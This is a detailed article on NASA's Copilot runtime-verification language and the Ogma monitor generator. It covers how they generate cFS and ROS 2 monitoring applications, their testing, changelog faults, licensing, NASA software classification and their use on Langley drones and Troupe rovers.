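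The ROS 2 paper leaves evaluation on a fixed clock to future work. It suggests putting monitors that use different inputs in separate packages to save processing time. This would also keep a fast input from shortening the time limits of unrelated requirements. A July 2026 entry in Perez and Goodloe's changelog records an option to control when a cFS application re-evaluates its monitors. The changelog has no such entry for ROS 2, so ROS 2 developers should check the actual call rate before relying on any time limit.

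### What Ogma builds around the monitor

Goodloe and colleagues distinguish two ways of adding a monitor to a flight system. Engineers can put it inside an existing component, where it can read the component's internal state, or run it as a separate application that receives the same messages as other applications. For cFS and ROS 2, Ogma generates separate applications, so the existing components stay as they are, but the monitor can check only what they publish.

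A generated cFS application automates work the team once did by hand for ICAROUS. It subscribes to the messages, copies the data into the monitor's variables, runs the monitors and handles the violations they report. The developer still has to specify which message carries each variable. Generated applications depended on ICAROUS, even for users who didn't need it, until version 1.7 removed the dependency in March 2025.

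The Monitoring ICAROUS project aimed to let an operator set requirements before each flight. Operators already set parameters such as the distance to keep from other aircraft, for example 250 feet horizontally or 50 feet vertically. Dutle and colleagues planned to turn these settings into FRETish requirements that the operator could read and edit, and then into monitors that would alert the operator to a violation. In their short example, the English requirement is a separation of "at least" 250 feet, but the FRETish version has `> 250`, so an intruder at exactly 250 feet and the same altitude violates only the FRETish version.

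Engineers normally install ICAROUS once and change only its settings between flights, but a new requirement produces new C code, which someone must build and install before take-off. Dutle and colleagues suggested including common monitors in advance and leaving their limits as parameters. Engineers could then change a separation distance without new code, but a new kind of requirement would still need it.

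ROS 2, the second version of the Robot Operating System, is a framework in which programs called nodes exchange messages on named channels called topics. Perez and colleagues give the example of a quadrotor in strong wind. If a motor's current and the wind speed both stay above their limits for 10 seconds, the current must fall to or below its limit within the next 10 seconds. Otherwise, the aircraft may lack the energy to reach its destination.

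Ogma takes this requirement and a file that gives each variable's type and topic, and generates a package with two nodes. The monitoring node subscribes to `motor/current` and `windspeed`, stores the latest value of each and runs the monitor. When the requirement fails, this node publishes a message on the topic `copilot/handlerpropROS_001`. The other node writes violations to the ROS 2 log, and developers can adapt this node to respond to them. Ogma also supplies the build scripts, so a developer can add the package to a larger system without editing the generated code.

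In the 2022 version, the violation message was empty, without even the time or the sensor values. A monitoring node published nothing when there was no violation, but a crashed node publishes nothing either, so a system that relies on these messages needs another way to tell whether the node is alive. The node also does not stop anything by itself. The paper contrasts it with ROSMonitoring, another tool, which can withhold a message that breaks a property.

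Since March 2023, Ogma has also generated monitoring components for F Prime, the framework from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory that ran on the Mars helicopter Ingenuity.

### A simulated stall and two industrial models

Perez and colleagues tested the stall monitor by connecting its C code to the X-Plane flight simulator through a plugin that showed the monitor's state on screen. They raised the aircraft's angle of attack until it stalled, which also reduced the airspeed. The monitor came on after 10 seconds below the threshold and stayed on after the recovery, as expected from the formula. If they used the formula as published, the plugin must have called `step` about once a second.

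This demonstration showed that the chain works from end to end, using one manoeuvre chosen to set off the alarm. Under the requirement, the monitor reports that the airspeed has stayed too low for too long, by which time the aircraft may already have stalled. An aircraft can also stall at high speed if it exceeds a critical angle of attack, and a monitor that reads only airspeed and altitude will not detect this.

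The other test used the Lockheed Martin challenge problems, a public set of ten industrial models built in the graphical design tool Simulink. The models come with requirements that domain experts wrote in English. Some of the same researchers had already written these requirements in FRETish and checked them against the models with model checkers, which search systematically for a violation or a proof that none exists. The new test used two of the problems, a finite state machine and a set of control-loop regulators. The team generated C code from each model, attached the Copilot monitors and used QuickCheck to feed the code random inputs.

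Some inputs set off the monitors, so the models did not satisfy all their requirements. The results were consistent with the earlier model checking, and QuickCheck returned them within seconds in cases where model checkers had timed out. This agreement is better evidence for Ogma's translation than the X-Plane flight, because two different methods analysed the same requirements. QuickCheck's speed is useful for finding violations. An input that sets off a correct monitor is conclusive, since anyone can replay it, but a random test that finds no violation is weak evidence that a model meets its requirements, and where a model checker timed out there was no verdict to compare it with.

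### Ogma in 2026, and the faults in its log

Ogma no longer relies on FRET as its only source of requirements. According to Perez and Goodloe, it gained a command that turns state diagrams into monitors in January 2025 and began reading requirements from CSV and Excel spreadsheets that March. In January 2026 it added support for state and sequence diagrams written in Mermaid, a text format for diagrams. These inputs suit teams that already keep their requirements in such documents, but teams that bypass FRET lose its explanations and simulator.

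Version 1.13, in March 2026, added formal analysis of specifications, including a consistency check. Requirements are consistent, in the usual sense, if they can all hold at once. For example, a rule that the airspeed must always stay below 90 m/s in flight would conflict with the stall requirement on any flight longer than ten seconds. Such a check cannot find a wrong call rate, because the rate depends on the application. In July, version 1.15 updated the cFS output for cFS 7.0, and version 1.16 followed in September.

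The same changelog records faults at several points between the requirement and the running application:

| Version | Fix | Where the fault lay |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (March 2024) | translation of the Boolean "equivalent to" operator | from formula to Copilot |
| 1.10 (September 2025) | handling of message fields | cFS application |
| 1.11 (November 2025) | condition negated in the state-machine monitor | from diagram to monitor |
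| 1.16 (September 2026) | external variables lost when merging specifications | combining specifications |
| 1.16 (September 2026) | two instances of the monitoring node created | ROS 2 package |

The entries are one line each and do not describe the consequences for users, but they show errors that CopilotVerifier's proof cannot catch. A reversed condition is already in the specification that the verifier checks against, and duplicate nodes and mishandled message fields are in code that it does not check.

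Hand-written connections can contain the same mistakes as generated ones, and they have to be checked afresh for every project. A correction to Ogma reaches everyone who regenerates their code, but an error in one of its templates can also reach every application built from it. The assembled application therefore needs testing with real messages, at the rates expected in flight. Ogma has helped with part of this testing since August 2025, when version 1.9 began to generate a testing package alongside the ROS 2 monitor.

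## Where the tools are used, and under what rules

Anyone can download, change and reuse Copilot and Ogma. But the code they generate must satisfy NASA's software engineering rules before it can fly on a NASA vehicle, and bringing a research project under those rules took several years.

### Licences and releases

Copilot has a BSD licence, which permits reuse, even in closed products, if the copyright notice stays in place. Ogma was first released on 22 November 2021 under the NASA Open Source Agreement, the agency's own licence. Version 1.10 replaced this with the Apache licence on 21 September 2025, according to Perez and Goodloe. Companies already use a lot of Apache-licensed software, so their lawyers are more likely to know the terms already.

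Copilot and Ogma both aim for a release every two months, though Ogma has sometimes missed one, as in July 2024 and May 2025. Copilot reached version 4.8 on 8 July 2026 (Dedden, Pike and colleagues, 2026, *copilot-language*), and Ogma reached version 1.16 on 21 September.

In late October 2026, LTS Haskell, a collection of Haskell packages that work together, still supplied Ogma 1.7, from March 2025. That version lacks several of the fixes described earlier, so engineers who install Ogma this way should check the changelog before relying on its output.

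### From research code to NASA Class D

In its early years, Copilot was effectively an academic project. Goodloe and colleagues recall many interns who would sketch an idea, build a prototype, write a paper and start again. Some of the monitors flew on Edge aircraft, and some were Byzantine fault-tolerant, meaning that they could keep working even if a faulty component sent conflicting data to different parts of the system. But the team never told NASA's flight safety staff that a monitor mitigated a hazard from the vehicle's hazard analysis, so the safety case for those flights did not depend on Copilot.

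Then NASA engineers asked whether Copilot could protect drone flights against unsafe mode changes and loss of separation from other aircraft. A monitor with that job counts as critical flight software, and NASA's software safety officials have to review and approve it. The governing document is NPR 7150.2, *NASA Software Engineering Requirements*, under which NASA sorts software into five classes:

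| Class | Software it covers |
|---|---|
| A | human-rated space systems |
| B | other space systems, and large aeronautics vehicles |
| C | mission support, aeronautic vehicles and major research facilities |
| D | basic science, engineering design, research and technology |
| E | design concepts, research and general-purpose software |

NASA assigns software a class and decides separately whether it is safety-critical. The two decisions together determine the minimum requirements, so a Class C label alone does not mean that lives depend on the software.

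Goodloe and colleagues explain that the monitors had to meet the Class C criteria, while the framework that generates them could be Class D. When Perez first announced Ogma, he said it was still research-only Class E software, not certified for use in aircraft or drones. Perez (2022) reported a "substantial effort" to bring Copilot up to Class D, and when he announced Ogma 1.0.8 in 2023, he said Ogma was going through the same process. By January 2025, Perez (2025), in *[ANN] Copilot 4.2*, was describing Copilot as Class D software.

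### NASA approval and FAA qualification

In 2020 Perez and colleagues wrote that Copilot was still a research effort, with "no plans to go through the FAA qualification process". Four years later, Goodloe and colleagues announced in a talk abstract that the team could certify the generated monitors as safety-critical flight software. The two statements concern different authorities, so the second does not reverse the first.

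The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates civil aviation. Tool qualification would let a manufacturer rely on Copilot's output in place of some of the checks that civil certification otherwise requires. The 2024 claim is about NASA's approval of software under its own rules. Neither the talk nor the 2026 paper by Scott and colleagues includes any plan for FAA qualification, so a civil manufacturer would have to verify each generated monitor much as it verifies other code.

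NASA's own abstract makes stronger claims than the slides for the same talk. According to the slides, work continues on making CopilotVerifier's evidence convincing enough for auditors of Class C missions. Scott and colleagues now report that Copilot's generated code has supported Class C missions, but they do not name the missions, and they call the verifier an essential piece "towards" an assurance argument at that level. Goodloe, Munoz and Perez also state in *Formal Methods for Space at NASA Langley* that NASA has flown monitors classified as mission support software. The developers agree about Class C use, but their accounts don't show what the safety officials asked for or how much weight those officials gave to the proofs.

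### How a change gets into Copilot

NPR 7150.2 required documents that a student project rarely has, including a software plan, a coding standard, written requirements and a design description. It also changed the team's daily work. Every change starts as an issue, a numbered entry in the project's public tracker that describes a fault or a proposal. The developers document, confirm and schedule the issue before anyone implements a solution. For a bug, they need a script that reproduces the fault in the existing code and shows that the proposed code fixes it. Each commit, or recorded change to the code, must mention its issue, and all tests must pass before the change joins the main version.

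An auditor can follow this trail in either direction. For example, the changelog entry for Ogma's duplicate ROS 2 nodes includes the number 564, which leads to the issue and then to the changed code. Outside contributors follow the same steps and must also sign a licence agreement.

Checking by hand that a team has followed such rules takes a lot of effort. In *Towards Streamlining Auditing for Compliance With Requirements in Open-Source Software at NASA*, Paradis, Perez and Davies (2025) propose automating part of this work. They applied Kaiaulu, a tool that analyses the records in software repositories, to Copilot. They defined four compliance metrics from the project's own process rules and examined how these related to code quality. The metrics are meant to help auditors find irregularities without reading every record.

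Perez writes in *On Streamlining Compliance of Haskell projects with NASA requirements* that the repository data can help the team check that it is "doing things minimally right", but cannot cover every NASA requirement. A program can confirm that a commit mentions an issue, but not that the issue describes the real problem. Since Perez also maintains Copilot, the study is better evidence that such checks are feasible than that Copilot would pass an independent audit.

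### Mode-change monitors on Langley's drones

The best-documented operational use is at NASA Langley, where the Safety Critical Avionics Systems Branch uses Copilot to monitor drone test flights, according to the project's website, Copilot (2025). In 2020, Perez and colleagues were still running monitors on a drone in a controlled environment.

Scott and colleagues describe monitors that have since flown. Working with a Langley team, they wrote properties of the flight software in Copilot and produced a cFS application that tracked the vehicle's status through messages from other components. The application warned of potentially dangerous mode changes before they occurred, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal. They describe only an alert, so a person or another system still had to act on it.

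To justify flying the monitors on the vehicle, the team supplied three kinds of evidence:

1. CopilotVerifier's proof that the generated C code matched the specification.
2. Randomized tests and memory measurements, as evidence that the monitors used bounded time and memory.
3. Randomized tests, as evidence that the monitors would not crash or raise exceptions.

The generated C has no loops or recursion, so the time for one step cannot grow without limit during a flight unless a handler causes the delay. This supports the measurements, although it does not guarantee that every step will finish within the measured maximum.

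This evidence helps to show that the monitor follows its specification and will not harm the drone, but not how well it detects dangerous mode changes. Scott and colleagues do not say whether an alert ever occurred in flight, how many flights the monitors made or how often they gave false alarms. Dangerous mode changes should be rare, so a lack of alerts would not count against the monitors, but without this information nobody outside the project can judge how useful they were.

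### Two monitors on the Troupe rovers

Copilot is also used on the ground, in NASA Ames's Troupe project, which is developing a fleet of rovers that map their surroundings together without human control. In *Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems through Ground Control Software*, Sljivo, Mavridou, Perez and colleagues connect monitors on the rovers to the project's assurance case, the structured argument that the system will work safely.

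A rover may hit an obstacle or get stuck if its position estimate is wrong. Its position sensor is noisy, so the software smooths the readings with a Kalman filter, which combines each new measurement with a prediction. Very large errors can make the filter's estimates inaccurate. Under Troupe's requirements, LOCIO, the application that calculates the position, must therefore discard out-of-range values and flag impossible jumps. A separate runtime monitor checks for invalid changes of location and poor data quality.

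Two cFS applications do the monitoring. Ogma and Copilot generate one, and the other is R2U2, a framework that combines temporal logic with probabilistic reasoning and models of how components wear out. A typical R2U2 property is that a rover must start moving shortly after a command to go forward. If it does not, the motor current can help show whether a motor has failed or the wheels are spinning in dust.

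One of the requirements concerns the sensor's quality level, which can be "critical", "low" or "good". The FRETish version requires a critical level to return to "low" within one second. If the three levels are mutually exclusive, a sensor that recovers straight from "critical" to "good" violates the requirement.

The choice of monitor could also change how long the one-second limit lasts if the formula counts it in steps. R2U2 takes one step a second, but the Copilot application takes one whenever new data arrives.

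The results travel by telemetry to the ground-control software, which keeps measures such as the number of position errors so far. These measures can be used to update the assurance case. For example, the team estimated at design time that each of two safeguards would stop 99% of large position errors from reaching the filter, and operating data could correct that estimate. However, a count of detected errors cannot confirm the 99% by itself, because it leaves out the errors that the safeguards miss. The team would also need an independent record of where the rovers were.

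### Users outside the project

Goodloe and colleagues report users in industry and academia and among hobbyists, but name none. The clearest independent case is Joey Hess, a programmer who built two packages on Copilot. The arduino-copilot package targets Arduino boards, which are small, cheap microcontrollers popular with hobbyists, and zephyr-copilot targets the Zephyr real-time operating system. In 2022 Perez noted that Hess had updated both immediately after a new Copilot release. The packages show that someone outside NASA could build on the language, though they are not evidence about monitoring aircraft.

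Other signs of adoption are weaker:

- **Linux distributions.** Fedora's *The Copilot Runtime Verification Framework* (2025) proposed Copilot as a feature of Fedora 42, but one of the proposal's two owners was Frank Dedden, a Copilot developer. Debian (2026) has a package for Ogma, which its own Haskell group maintains. Both make installation easier without showing that anyone uses the tools.
- **Space ROS.** Perez (2023), in *[ANN] NASA's Ogma 1.0.9*, calls Ogma one of the recommended monitoring tools for this version of ROS 2 for space applications. A recommendation is not a mission.
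- **Downloads.** Copilot's language package had 19,561 downloads by the summer of 2026, including 184 in the latest 30 days. Automated build systems also download packages, so the number of people is probably much smaller.
- **Contributors.** An automated count from around mid-2025, Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / Copilot-Language / copilot issue stats*, found 25 people who had filed issues and 13 who had submitted code. Eleven of the 13 had done so within the past year. This fits with the decision, which Perez announced in *[ANN] NASA's Ogma 1.6.0*, to accept outside contributions to both tools.

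There appears to be no public account of a Copilot monitor catching an unplanned violation in flight, and no independent evaluation of Copilot's use in flight. Almost everything known about that use comes from the tools' developers. They are often frank about limitations in their papers, but they have had little reason to publish a comparison that might favor another tool.

### Barriers to adoption

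Copilot specifications are Haskell programs, and few flight software engineers know Haskell. Ogma reduces this problem by letting users start from structured English, diagrams or spreadsheets, but somebody still has to understand the generated specification well enough to review it.

For the maintainers, the shortage of skills is harder to avoid. Copilot mostly uses simple Haskell, but CopilotVerifier inherits a much more advanced style from Crucible, the library that models the compiled C code. Scott and colleagues find it difficult to hire developers who know all the necessary features, and training takes time. The advanced style also lets Haskell's type checker catch many mistakes when they change the verifier and guarantee, for instance, that every query to the solver is well typed. The team is still weighing whether these benefits justify the difficulty of hiring and training.

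Goodloe and colleagues think the project could not have succeeded without a full-time employee to lead development and a contractor to work on documentation. Student work, which had once driven the project, became purely exploratory. Certification staff needed a lot of education about formal verification, which is still continuing. The open-source release alone took almost 18 months and required security reviews, signed releases from everyone who had worked on the code and a legal review of every library's licence. Users helped to secure funding, but a research group with no users yet would have to find the money for much of this work in advance.

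Frequent releases create work for users as well. Copilot 3.10, for example, changed how handlers receive structs, and Perez warned that users might need to adapt their systems. A drone project with an approved monitor can stay on its old version and miss later fixes. If it upgrades, it has to regenerate the C code and run the verifier and the tests again, and it may have to return to the safety officials.
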